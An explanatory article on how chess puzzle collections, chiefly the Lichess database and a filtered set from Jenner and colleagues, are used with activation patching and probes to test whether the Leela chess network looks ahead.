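# Chess puzzle datasets for testing whether neural networks calculate ahead

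## Calculation, pattern recognition and the network under study

A chess puzzle is a position, usually from a real game, in which the solver has to find the one move that is clearly better than all the others. Books and websites collect puzzles for practice. Researchers use the same collections to study whether a neural network that plays chess well works out what will happen some moves later or has only learned a very large number of rules about what good moves look like. Chess suits this question because people already know what working out future moves involves, and because some networks now play well enough that either answer is plausible.

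A puzzle is poor evidence that a network calculates ahead if a simple rule of thumb finds the right move, because the network may have used only that rule. The choice of positions therefore matters a lot, and it rests on the distinction between calculation and pattern recognition, which chess players and psychologists drew long before anyone trained a network on the game.

### Calculation and recognition in human players

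Players calculate when they work out a sequence of moves and replies in their heads before choosing a move. They might consider knight takes pawn, king takes knight, queen gives check, and continue until the position is clear enough to judge. (A move here means one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. Only set phrases such as "mate in two" count a turn by each side as one move.) With pattern recognition, a player who has seen a similar arrangement of pieces before may know what to play without working through the sequence. In a knight fork, for example, one knight attacks two pieces at once, and the shape is distinctive enough that even a casual player spots it at a glance.

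The classic evidence on how strong players combine calculation and pattern recognition comes from *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), first published in Dutch in 1946. De Groot, then a psychology student and active international player, ran the experiments between 1938 and 1943. He showed each subject an unfamiliar position from a tournament or match game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if the game were their own. The subjects included six grandmasters, among them the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, as well as masters and club players of various strengths.

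In the position he used most often, de Groot compared five grandmasters with five strong Amsterdam club players, whom he classed as experts. The grandmasters calculated barely further ahead. Each player's deepest line averaged 6.8 moves for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. The grandmasters considered 4.2 different first moves against the experts' 3.4, and mentioned 35 moves in all against 31. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did.

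The winning move gave up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, and many of the weaker players never mentioned it. De Groot writes that most of them had much more difficulty taking such a move seriously than calculating deeply enough. He concluded that experience had given the masters a large store of typical situations and the methods typical of each, so they knew almost at once where to look.

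De Groot's sample was small, with five players in each group and only one position, and individual results varied widely, with the experts' deepest lines ranging from three moves to ten. Later think-aloud experiments supported his overall conclusion but also found that grandmasters search faster than experts. The grandmasters in his study did calculate, nearly seven moves deep, and the lines they calculated were better than the experts'.

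In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to study the store of familiar situations directly. A master, a good amateur and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. From middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 on the right squares, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master's advantage came from remembering positions in familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon call chunks, and not simply from a better memory.

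Chase and Simon located the chunks by timing the subjects' hands, assuming that a pause of more than two seconds between pieces marked the start of a new chunk. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one colour. Some chunks were attacks. Chase and Simon identified 18 strong attacks in the positions, mostly against the king, and in 11 of them the master had placed at least two of the attacking pieces as part of one chunk. This matters for puzzles because it means a strong player's memory holds ways of attacking a king as well as ways of arranging pawns. The result for random boards needs a small correction, because across many later experiments strong players kept some advantage there, though a much smaller one than with real positions.

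Recognition can also mislead. De Groot was one of his own subjects in a separate experiment with very short viewing times. He noticed that a position with a hemmed-in black king resembled a famous game by the nineteenth-century master Paul Morphy, and at first he wrongly thought Black was facing mate after a series of sacrifices. Then he counted the pieces, found that Black was well ahead, and decided that Black was probably winning.

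### A puzzle that either method can solve

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, explain their experiments with one puzzle, which is the running example from here on. Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column (or file), from a to h, and a number for its row. White is to move and plays a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with a pawn, because the white queen guards g8 and the king cannot move there. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along the h-file.

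The puzzle is an example of a tactic, a short sequence of moves, usually checks, captures and threats, that wins material or the game. It is also a forcing line, since Black has only one reply. A puzzle's principal variation is the recorded best sequence of play for both sides. A move's target square is the square where the moved piece lands. Here the target squares are g6, g6 again for the capture, and h4.

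A player can find the knight move by calculating. She looks at checks first because they leave the opponent few replies. The knight's check leaves one reply to consider, after which she looks for another check, finds the rook move and confirms that the king has nowhere to go. The calculation is three moves long and has no branches.

She can also find it by recognizing the pattern. The king stands in the corner, the queen covers its way out and a rook can reach the file at the edge of the board. Chess teachers have names for mates like this. In Anastasia's mate, for example, a knight and a rook trap the king between the side of the board and one of its own pieces, often after the attacker sacrifices a queen or rook to reach the position. Someone who has seen a dozen such finishes may well sacrifice the knight because similar sacrifices have worked before, and check the details afterwards or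 not at all.

Both players give the same answer, so the answer does not show which method either used. De Groot could ask his subjects to think aloud, but researchers studying a network have only its moves and the numbers inside it to go by.

### Leela Chess Zero

Most of the work has been on the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with an external search program, which runs the network on a great many possible future positions and pools the results. The search program compares future moves by design, so the full engine's strength is not evidence of what the network does by itself. Jenner and colleagues therefore switched the search off and ran the network once on each position. "Leela" below means this network without the search program.

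It still plays very well. On Lichess, a free chess website, a bot that used only the move probabilities of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, which is clearly below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

Leela is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while Leela uses one token for each of the 64 squares. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. At every layer, each square has its own list of 768 numbers, called its activation, which starts as a description of what stands on the square and changes from layer to layer. Each layer contains 24 attention heads, components that move information between squares, so after a few layers the activation on h4 can carry information about pieces elsewhere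 on the board. The input also supplies some of the geometry of chess, because it encodes for each square which other squares a piece of some type could reach from it in one move.

The network has a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head, which gives probabilities that the player to move will win, draw or lose. The policy head computes its score for a move from the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. In the running example, the score of the knight sacrifice depends on the activations on the knight's starting square and g6. Information about h4, where the mate will happen, can affect that score only if earlier layers have moved it to one of those two squares. Most of the experiments on Leela use this fact.

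Leela's training does not show how the network finds its moves. An earlier Leela network, working with the external search, produced the training data, and the new network learned to reproduce the results in a single pass. It might have done so by learning to compute future moves internally, or by learning many rules that usually agree with the search results.

The original network receives the last eight board positions as input. Jenner and colleagues made one change, training it further until it behaved the same with only the current position. They did this because they planned to alter positions piece by piece, and would otherwise have had to invent a matching history for each alteration. The retrained network was as strong as the original.

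### Look-ahead and search

A person who calculates both looks ahead and searches, but research on networks has to separate the two. Look-ahead is a network's use of internal representations of future moves to choose its current move. Search is the comparison of several possible lines of play. A network that represented the knight sacrifice, the capture and the rook's mate, and chose the sacrifice because of what followed, would be looking ahead. To be searching, it would also have to represent another line, such as one starting with a rook move, and choose between the two.

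A network could look ahead without comparing lines. It might follow a single promising line and, if that line ended badly, fall back on a move that seemed safe by some general rule. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead, and say that they did not test whether it compares lines. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, reports evidence that Leela does consider several sequences of moves, and that how it looks ahead varies a great deal with the position.

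### Measuring what happens inside

The main tool is activation patching, which measures how much the output depends on one particular piece of the network's internal state. It needs two positions. One is the puzzle itself. The other is a corrupted position, the same puzzle with one small change that makes the winning move fail. In the running example a pawn on h6 would do, because it would stand between the rook on h4 and the king. The experiment then runs as follows:

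1. Run the network on the corrupted position and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original puzzle, but at one chosen place, such as square h4 in layer 10, overwrite the activation with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish as normal, and see how far the probability of the correct move has dropped.

A large drop means that the overwritten activation held information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions. If the positions differ in many ways, many patches will cause a drop, and the experiment will provide little evidence about look-ahead in particular. The change between the positions therefore has to be small and carefully chosen.

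Researchers measure the drop in log odds. If the network gives the correct move a probability p, its log odds are

log(p / (1 − p)),

with the natural logarithm. Jenner and colleagues report an average fall of 1.88 for one important kind of patch. Suppose the probability was 50% to begin with. The odds are then 1 to 1 and the log odds are 0. After the patch the log odds are −1.88, so the odds are e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, and the probability is 0.153 / 1.153, which is about 13%.

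An average fall in log odds does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, because the size of the drop depends on the starting probability. A fall of 1.88 always divides the odds by about 6.6, but it takes a move from 90% to 58%, and from 99% only to 94%.

Patching shows that the network uses information stored on a square, but not what that information is. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact, such as the move to be played two moves from now, from the network's activations. However, the probe might compute the answer itself from the placement of the pieces. To guard against this, Jenner and colleagues train the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network, the training must have put the information there in a form that is easy to read. A successful probe does not show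 that the network uses the information, so the two methods work best together.

### What makes a position useful

These tools help only with positions where look-ahead and simple rules would lead the network to play different moves or would produce different activity inside it.

A network might follow the rule "sacrifice on g6 when the king is in the corner and the queen guards g8". With the extra pawn on h6, it will still sacrifice the knight and get nothing in return. A network that follows the line as far as the rook's check will not make the sacrifice. Both networks play the same move in the unaltered puzzle, but their internal activations should differ. The rule mentions only the king, the queen and g6, so there is no reason for the activation on h4 to matter more to the first network than those on dozens of other squares. If a network represents the rook's coming move, overwriting the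 activation on h4 should substantially impair its choice of move.

Rules can be more detailed than this one. A rule might also require a clear h-file and a rook that can reach it, and then it would pass both tests. A network with 109 million parameters has room for a great many detailed rules, some of which may cover whole sequences of moves, much as a player remembers Anastasia's mate together with the sacrifice that leads up to it. No single position can exclude such rules, but a dataset can include so many positions, with such different details, that covering them all would take an implausible number of rules. Positions in which the familiar-looking move is a mistake are especially valuable. So are positions that hardly ever arise in games, because a network has had little chance to learn rules for them.

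## The Lichess puzzle database

Most of the positions in this research come, unchanged or altered, from the Lichess puzzle database. Lichess publishes it as a free file, and the version dated 29 July 2026 holds 6,057,356 puzzles. Lichess made them by searching 600 million games that already had computer analysis, which took more than 100 years of processor time.

Lichess built its puzzle database for people who want to practise tactics, and it selects positions using rules that suit them. Researchers can therefore find only positions that meet those rules.

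### From a game to a puzzle

The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with a game in which an engine has already evaluated the positions. The engine is Stockfish, a search program that is among the strongest in the world. It gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so a score of 300 means that one side is about as well off as if it were three pawns ahead.
2. Look for a move after which the evaluation jumps in the opponent's favour. The player has made a mistake, and the opponent may be able to punish it.
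3. Analyse the resulting position again, letting Stockfish examine 40 million positions. Keep it only if one move is clearly best and any other would leave the solver considerably worse off.
4. Play that move, then Stockfish's preferred reply, and repeat the test for the solver's next move.
5. Stop when the game is over or when the solver would have more than one good move, and store the line up to that point.

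The stored line is the puzzle's principal variation. Each of the solver's moves is the only good one, but the opponent's moves are the ones Stockfish rates best. Other defences might need equally precise answers, but the file doesn't include those lines.

Lichess gives no figure for how much worse the alternatives must be. It makes an exception for immediate checkmate, where any mating move solves the puzzle. A mate in one can also be the only accepted answer when other moves win comfortably. In the forum thread *error in new puzzle (played only 50 times)*, a user objected to a puzzle of this kind in which two other moves left the solver ahead by 3.6 and 3.4 pawns. A network that chose either of them would fail the puzzle even though the move wins.

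One of Lichess's sample records shows the format. White's queen is giving check from f7, and Black can move the king to d7 or d8. The record contains this position and four moves: king to d7, bishop to e6 with check, king to d8, and queen to f8 mate. The first move is Black's mistake from the game, so the puzzle starts one move after the stored position. Running a network on the stored position would therefore test whether it makes the opponent's mistake.

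Each record also links to the game it came from, which is useful for the original Leela network because it needs the preceding positions as well as the current one. For *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) downloaded the source games and replayed them up to the puzzle to test the original network with the real history instead of using Jenner and colleagues' retrained version.

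### Why a single solution helps

The probability that Leela's policy head gives a good move is a reasonable measure of how well the network handles the position if no other move is good, but it can be badly misleading if two moves are equally good. For example, the network might give each of them 45%, and activation patching might change this to 20% and 70%. The log odds of the first move fall by about 1.2, which looks like serious damage, but the network still has a 90% chance of choosing a good move. In a puzzle, any probability taken away from the correct move must go to a worse one.

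The rule also fixes the solver's later moves. In the running example, Jenner and colleagues could look for information about the rook's mate on h4 because the record includes that square. If White had several good ways to continue after the capture on g6, the network might have represented any of them, and an experiment on one square could have missed it. The exception for mates in one weakens this advantage a little, because at the end of a mating line, a move to a different square may also give mate.

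Programs that invent new puzzles also use the rule. The system in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), for instance, rewards a generated position for passing a uniqueness check similar to Lichess's.

Even when a puzzle has only one correct answer, a network may find it by recognizing a pattern, such as a simple knight fork, rather than by calculating ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a much weaker network to discard the easy puzzles before running their experiments.

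### Themes

Lichess labels each puzzle with themes. Many are tactical ideas, such as fork or sacrifice, while others describe the stage of the game, the length of the solution or the size of the advantage at the end. Lichess introduced the labels when it announced the collection in *new puzzles are here*. They let players work on a particular weakness, such as rook endgames.

A program assigns the themes by applying rules to the solution line. Some rules only require counting moves, so a line that ends in mate on the solver's second turn is a mate in two. Others require comparing positions along the line. In another sample record, White's bishop stands on e1 between a white rook on f1 and a black rook on d1. The bishop goes to a5 with check, Black blocks with a pawn, and the white rook captures the black rook. The label is "discovered attack", which means that one piece moves out of the way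 of another. A program can detect this by checking whether the capture passes over a square that the first piece left.

Someone has to write such rules by hand. In the forum thread *On Making a Puzzle Creation Algorithm*, one participant compares them to the old practice of tuning a chess engine's evaluation by hand and warns that they can easily get out of control. Under the original plan for the Lichess program, which ecosyste.ms reproduces under the title *lichess puzzler*, people would check and categorize every puzzle. Lichess now describes automatic labels and player votes that refine those labels and determine a separate popularity score.

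The labels are useful for finding puzzles but too rough to define an experiment without further checks. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found that the theme for mates in five also contains longer mates. They kept only the 4,465 puzzles with a forced mate in exactly five moves.

Lichess counts only the solver's moves when it classifies puzzles by length, so its "short" puzzles, which have two moves by the solver and one reply, have three moves in the sense used here. In November 2025, the four length categories on Lichess's *Puzzle Themes* page added up to about 5.8 million puzzles. About 14% have one move by the solver, 52% have two, 26% have three and 8% have four or more. One-move puzzles are of little use for studying look-ahead, because the record has no later move for the network to represent. Even the longest category has 472,084 puzzles.

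### Ratings

Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle. The puzzle's rating goes down if the player solves it and up if the player fails.

The calculation uses Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo system familiar from chess tournaments. Under Elo, a player with rating R has an expected score against a puzzle with rating P of

1 / (1 + 10^((P − R)/400)).

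A player with the same rating as the puzzle should solve it half the time, and a player rated 200 points higher should solve it about 76% of the time. Glicko-2 also tracks the uncertainty in each rating. The sample mate in two has a rating of 1760 and a deviation of 80, so its true difficulty probably lies between about 1600 and 1920.

These ratings measure how hard a puzzle is for people, which may differ from how hard it is for a network, though puzzles that are harder for people tend to be harder for networks too. Miłosz and colleagues tested a Leela network with 191 million parameters, larger than the one Jenner and colleagues studied, on 100,000 puzzles. The puzzles it solved had an average rating of 1,429, and those it failed averaged 2,190. But it failed one puzzle rated only 1,096, whose solution gave up both rooks for the queen. The network ranked that solution fifth among the legal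 moves, with a probability of 10%.

### The test set of Ruoss and colleagues

Researchers often compare chess networks on the same 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues assembled the set for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) to test networks they had trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The puzzles' ratings run from 399 to 2867. A network solves a puzzle only if it plays every move of the solver's line correctly.

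Scoring the whole line is stricter than scoring each move, because one wrong move fails the puzzle. On their own 100,000 puzzles, Miłosz and colleagues found that the Leela network chose the wrong move in 6,840 of the 231,739 positions where it was the solver's turn, or about 3%. It failed about 6% of the puzzles. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), which tests language models trained on chess, reports both measures because of this difference.

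A network can get the whole line right without foreseeing it. At each turn, it receives the position after the opponent's reply and has to choose only one move. It might get through a long combination by finding a promising check each time. Ruoss and colleagues attribute their networks' success to good evaluations applied one move at a time. A high score is therefore evidence of tactical skill, but testing for look-ahead requires experiments on the network's internals.

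The table gives a selection of scores.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela network available in 2024 | Policy head | 88.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, 270 million parameters | Evaluates every legal move | 95.4% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela network available in 2024 | External search | 99.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
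| Leela network, 191 million parameters | Policy head | 93.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela network, 191 million parameters | Evaluates the position after every legal move | 97.2% | Monroe and colleagues |
| The same network after further training by self-play | Policy head | 94.7% | Miłosz and colleagues |

The newer figures come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) and from the August 2026 work by Miłosz and colleagues. The best version that Miłosz and colleagues trained by self-play scored 94.7%. The networks that evaluate every legal move have an advantage over the policy head because the program runs them once for each move and compares the results, which amounts to an external search one move deep. The policy scores are the relevant ones for judging what a network does by itself in a single run.

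Small differences in the table mean little. With 10,000 puzzles, the statistical uncertainty on a score near 94% is about half a percentage point either way. Scores also vary with how researchers run the test. Monroe and colleagues retested the 270-million-parameter network and got 94.2%, whereas Ruoss and colleagues had reported 95.4%. Some researchers require the exact recorded line, while Miłosz and colleagues accept any winning move where there are several. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) points out that an exact match with Stockfish may not be a representative measure when several strong moves are available.

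The set is also becoming too easy. Monroe and colleagues say performance on it is approaching saturation and suggest that new measures may be necessary. Miłosz and colleagues built a set of 20,000 puzzles rated at least 2400. The Leela network that solves over 93% of the standard set solved 60% of these.

### Overlap with training games

The puzzles come from games on Lichess, so a network trained on Lichess games may have already seen a test position. Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, with Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move in each position. The training data would therefore have included the answer to any puzzle position that appeared in those games.

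Ruoss and colleagues found that 133 of the 10,000 puzzles' starting positions (1.33%) were in the training data. Memorizing these positions could raise a network's score by at most 1.33 percentage points, which is too little to explain a score of 95% but more than some of the gaps between networks. The count includes only identical positions, so a position with one pawn on a different square would count as new even though the solution might be the same.

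Leela learned from games it played against itself. The 191-million-parameter network, for example, used games from a training run in April 2024. Such games may repeat human openings, but they are unlikely to include a middlegame position from a game between two amateurs. This makes it much harder to explain Leela's correct answers as memories of particular puzzles. Leela may still have learned general rules from self-play, since forks and back-rank mates happen there too.

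A network's family name doesn't show whether its training games overlap with the puzzles. Monroe and colleagues used much the same design for Maia-3, which predicts the moves people will play, and trained it on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025. Anyone testing Maia-3 on Lichess puzzles would have to check whether those games include the ones the puzzles came from.

### Positions that never become puzzles

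In a puzzle, one line succeeds and the rest are clearly worse. This rule makes puzzles convenient, but it excludes most of the decisions in an ordinary game, such as choosing among three reasonable moves when one is slightly better. It also makes puzzles a weak test of search, because a network can follow the right line without weighing it against a close alternative.

The database excludes most strategic choices for a similar reason. Moving a knight to a better square may improve a position by a fraction of a pawn, and other moves will often be nearly as good. *Open sourced positional puzzles* was created because there were far fewer strategic exercises than tactical ones. It contains 2,200 positions from the Lichess games with strategic best moves, which its compiler found with the help of three very strong players.

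Quiet moves, which give no check and capture nothing, can appear in solutions if they win by force. In one of Lichess's sample records, the solution ends with a black queen moving from e3 to b6, a quiet move that threatens mate on b2.

Because each puzzle begins with an opponent's mistake, the database lacks many defensive tasks, such as positions where the opponent has attacked well and only one move holds. Lichess does include some defensive puzzles under the theme "equality", in which the solver has to find the only way to reach an even position, but they seem to be rare. On the November 2025 page, Lichess sorts puzzles by their final evaluation into equality (up to 200 centipawns), advantage (200 to 600) and crushing (above 600), with a separate category for checkmates. Advantage puzzles make up 30% of the total, crushing puzzles 39% and checkmates 30%. If every puzzle belongs to exactly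 one of the four categories, only about 43,000 puzzles, less than 1%, are equality puzzles.

The database's most important omission for testing look-ahead is combinations that look right but fail. The running example with the extra pawn on h6 is one such position. White has to play something else, and if several other moves are about equally good, the position cannot be a puzzle. Anyone who opens a Lichess puzzle therefore knows that something works, and a network that sacrifices whenever the position looks right will score higher on puzzles than its ability to calculate justifies.

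Puzzles do contain tempting wrong moves. Miłosz and colleagues show an endgame, rated 2613, in which Leela's two top-ranked captures both lose and only a quiet pawn move wins. In another puzzle, more than one knight move gives a discovered check, but only the one in which the knight also gives check leads to mate. These positions can catch a network that relies on a crude rule, but they do not test whether it can recognize that no combination works.

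Miłosz and colleagues also found that training a network on puzzles can make it better at puzzles but worse at chess. They trained a copy of the 191-million-parameter Leela network directly on puzzle solutions, after removing their test puzzles from the training data. Its score on the 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, and on the hardest set from 60% to 68%. It then played 1,000 games against the original network, winning 169 and losing 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute its weaker play to the difference between a fixed set of puzzle positions and the positions that the network reaches in its own games. The network could also have lost games because it had learned to play combinations that do not work, but the results alone are not enough to tell whether it had.

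## Filtering puzzles against a weaker network

Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles that Leela was unlikely to solve with a simple rule of thumb. They took 900,000 puzzles from the Lichess database and discarded those that were easy for a much weaker chess network, along with some others that would have been awkward to study, which left about 22,500.

The weaker network is Little Demon 2, a relative of Leela with 390,000 parameters. Leela is about 280 times as large. Both networks give a probability for every legal move. Jenner and colleagues reasoned that if such a small network gives a move a high probability, the move probably follows from some simple feature of the position. If Little Demon 2 gives a move a very low probability and Leela gives it a high one, Leela must be using something that the small network lacks, which could be look-ahead.

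### The selection rules

A puzzle stayed in the set if it met four conditions:

1. The recorded line has at least three moves.
2. Little Demon 2 gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
3. Leela gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%.
4. Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's first reply a probability of at least 50%.

The minimum length excludes one-move puzzles, which have no future move to look for. Most lines in the filtered set have two moves by the solver, some have three, and very few have more.

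The 10% limit also removes some puzzles that Little Demon 2 fails. For example, if Little Demon 2 gives the winning move a probability of 30% and a losing move 40%, it fails the puzzle, but a slightly better network might rank the winning move first for equally simple reasons. A network can also play the right first move because it looks attractive, without any information about why it wins. This is less likely when Little Demon 2 gives the move a very low probability.

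Jenner and colleagues wanted every move by the solver to be hard to find, so they applied the limit to the later moves too. This makes longer lines less likely to pass, other things being equal. If each solver move had an independent one-in-four chance of meeting the limit, one in 16 lines with two solver moves would pass, but only one in 64 with three.

Leela must give each solver move a probability of at least 50%, so the recorded move is always its top choice. The experiments look for information about a particular future move, and the Lichess record identifies that move only if Leela is following the winning line. When Leela chooses a wrong move, it may be representing any of many wrong continuations, and the record does not show which.

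Leela's probabilities for the later moves come from separate runs, each on the position after the opponent's reply. A high probability for the rook's checkmating move therefore does not mean that Leela represented that move before sacrificing the knight.

The condition on the opponent's reply supplements the Lichess uniqueness rule, which covers only the solver's moves. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that an opponent with two good replies would make the experiments much harder, because the solver's next move might depend on the reply and researchers would not know which move to look for. Little Demon 2 is a sensible choice for testing this condition, since a reply that even a weak network predicts is probably obvious.

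Because the filter relies on Little Demon 2's move probabilities, it can accept puzzles in which the opponent's reply is obvious but not forced. For example, Little Demon 2 might assign 60% to capturing a sacrificed piece when leaving it alone is just as good. The puzzle would still pass, although a strong defender might play something else.

### The rules applied to the running example

Jenner and colleagues do not give the networks' probabilities for the running example, so the ones below are invented.

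| Move | Little Demon 2 | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6 | 3% | 80% |
| Pawn takes knight | 100% | 100% |
| Rook to h4, mate | 6% | 95% |

The puzzle passes because the line has three moves, Little Demon 2 gives each of White's moves a probability below 10%, and Leela gives each well over 50%. Black's reply gets 100% because the capture is the only legal move.

Now suppose that one number changes and the others stay the same:

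- Little Demon 2 gives the knight move 15% instead of 3%. The 10% limit removes the puzzle, even though the small network may still prefer several other moves.
- Little Demon 2 gives the rook move 60% instead of 6%. The same limit removes the puzzle, because the sacrifice is hard to find but the mate is easy once Black has taken the knight.
- Leela gives the knight move 40% instead of 80%. The puzzle fails the requirement on Leela, even if 40% is still more than it gives any other move.
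- Leela gives the rook move 45% instead of 95%. The puzzle fails the same requirement, although Leela chose the right first move.

This puzzle will always meet the condition on the reply because the capture is Black's only legal move. If the king could also step aside, Little Demon 2 might give 45% to the capture and 55% to the king move, and the filter would discard the puzzle. The puzzle would fail the length condition if it began after the capture, because the line would then consist of the rook move alone.

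### Why a network and not human ratings

Jenner and colleagues filtered the puzzles with Little Demon 2 instead of the difficulty rating that Lichess gives every puzzle. They preferred the network because its probabilities relate more directly to what is hard for a neural network and avoid the peculiarities of human players. The method also works where no human ratings exist, which would be the case in most other fields.

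A rating also covers the whole puzzle. If the first move is hard and the second is trivial, the rating doesn't show which one people missed, whereas Little Demon 2 gives a separate probability for each move.

Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and checking that they seemed interesting. They did not adjust the thresholds based on the experimental results. If they had tried several thresholds and kept the one that produced the largest effects, the size of those effects would have been partly due to that choice, and readers could not have told how much.

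This procedure reintroduces some human judgment. The filter uses only network probabilities, but researchers with chess knowledge chose its cut-offs partly because the surviving puzzles looked interesting to them, and a surprising sacrifice is close to the standard idea of an interesting puzzle.

### Conflicting accounts of the thresholds

Diogo Cruz reused the filtered set in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* but described its rules differently. One appendix attributes thresholds of 5% for difficulty and 70% for the reply to Jenner and colleagues. Another, on how the team made the set, repeats these figures but applies the difficulty limit only to the first move.

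| Condition | Jenner and colleagues | Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| Little Demon 2, solver's moves | At most 10% on every one | Less than 5% on the first |
| Leela | At least 50% on every solver move | At least 50% on each of the first three moves, including the reply |
| Little Demon 2, opponent's reply | At least 50% | More than 70% |

Each version rejects some puzzles that the other accepts. If Little Demon 2 gave the knight move 8%, the running example would pass under the first version and fail under the second. If it gave the knight move 3% and the rook move 60%, the results would be reversed.

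Anyone can test the two accounts by running Little Demon 2 on the filtered puzzles and checking the probabilities it gives to moves. Cruz's account is wrong if any first move gets between 5% and 10%, and the published account is wrong if any later solver move gets more than 10%. The instructions in the repository of Jenner and colleagues point to downloadable copies of Little Demon 2, the filtered puzzles and the unfiltered ones. They also name the script that generates the set, but they don't include the thresholds.

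The running example gives a small reason to suspect that the difficulty limit covered only the first move. After the sacrifice and the capture, White has a mate in one. Under the published rule, Little Demon 2 must give this mate a probability of no more than 10%, and the same applies to the last move of every mate in two in the set. Cruz found enough mates in two to analyse them separately. However, a network with 390,000 parameters will miss some mates in one, and there could be plenty of these among the 900,000 puzzles available.

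The difference affects what kind of foresight the set can test. Under the published rule, the solver's second move is hard to find even when the position is on the board, so representing it in advance is harder still. If the limit applied only to the first move, many of the later moves might be easy, such as an obvious mate. Leela would still have to represent them before they were possible, but recognizing them would take much less skill.

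Cruz loosened the filter for another set, made up of lines exactly seven moves long. Few of these were available, so he allowed Little Demon 2 to give the first move a probability of up to 20% and dropped the condition on the opponent's reply. He obtained about 2,200 puzzles, but more of them may have an easy first move. In more of them, the opponent may also have had a reasonable alternative, which would make it less certain that the recorded seventh move is the one to look for.

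### More sacrifices than before

The filter changed the mix of puzzles as well as their difficulty. In 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, meaning the opponent captures the piece that just moved. Jenner and colleagues found that this happens in 83% of the filtered puzzles.

These percentages are enough to work out how often each kind of puzzle survived. They correspond to 423,000 of the original 900,000 puzzles (47%) and 18,675 of the 22,500 that remain (83%). The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

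| First two moves | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the same square | 423,000 | 18,675 | 4.4% |
| Land on different squares | 477,000 | 3,825 | 0.8% |

A puzzle in which the opponent captures the moved piece was therefore about five and a half times as likely to survive.

Jenner and colleagues attribute this to sacrifices. In many of these puzzles, including the running example, the solver gives up a piece and the opponent takes it, which Jenner and colleagues suggest may make the puzzles harder for the weak network. This is plausible because putting a piece where the opponent can take it for nothing is nearly always a blunder, so even a very small network can learn to give such moves a low probability. Learning the exceptions is harder because each one depends on details elsewhere on the board.

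The requirement that Little Demon 2 give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50% may also have contributed. Capturing a piece is often the most obvious reply. When the opponent does not capture the moved piece, there may be several sensible replies, and the small network is more likely to divide its probability among them. The 83% is the result of all the rules together, so it does not show how much comes from the difficulty of sacrifices and how much from the obviousness of captures. Applying the rules one at a time to the unfiltered puzzles would separate the two effects.

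A shared landing square is also only a rough sign of a sacrifice. If a white knight takes a black knight and a pawn recaptures, both moves land on the same square, but White has only traded equal pieces. A solver can also sacrifice a piece by leaving it under attack while moving another, and the first two moves then usually land on different squares. So the share of true sacrifices in the set could be higher or lower than 83%.

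The shift affects any average taken over the whole set. Same-square puzzles outnumber the others nearly five to one, whereas they made up slightly less than half of the original collection. Since Jenner and colleagues generally found stronger effects in same-square puzzles, an average over the filtered set overstates what a more typical mixture of hard puzzles would show. They report the two groups separately in an appendix, but fewer than 4,000 puzzles fall outside the same-square group, and even those had to be hard for Little Demon 2 and have an obvious reply.

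### Whether difficult puzzles require look-ahead

The filter's main weakness is that a puzzle can be hard for Little Demon 2 without requiring look-ahead. The two networks differ in several ways, any of which could explain why one finds a move and the other does not.

The most obvious difference between Leela and Little Demon 2 is size. Leela has 280 times as many parameters, so it can store far more patterns. A hypothetical third network, as large as Leela, might never represent a future move and have only detailed rules, including one that covers the knight sacrifice on g6. Little Demon 2 has no room for such a specific rule and gives the sacrifice a probability of 3%. If Jenner and colleagues had filtered the puzzles with this hypothetical network in place of Leela, they would still have found puzzles that the large network solved and the small one did not, but the large network would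 have solved them all without looking ahead.

The networks also have different architectures. Little Demon 2 is a convolutional network, which usually combines information from neighbouring squares, layer by layer. Leela's attention heads can move information between any two squares in one layer. A small convolutional network may therefore do badly when the important pieces are far apart, as the queen, knight and rook can be in a mating attack, even if the position only requires seeing how they work together.

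So the small network may fail only because it lacks some knowledge, such as a mating pattern that an experienced player would recognize without calculating.

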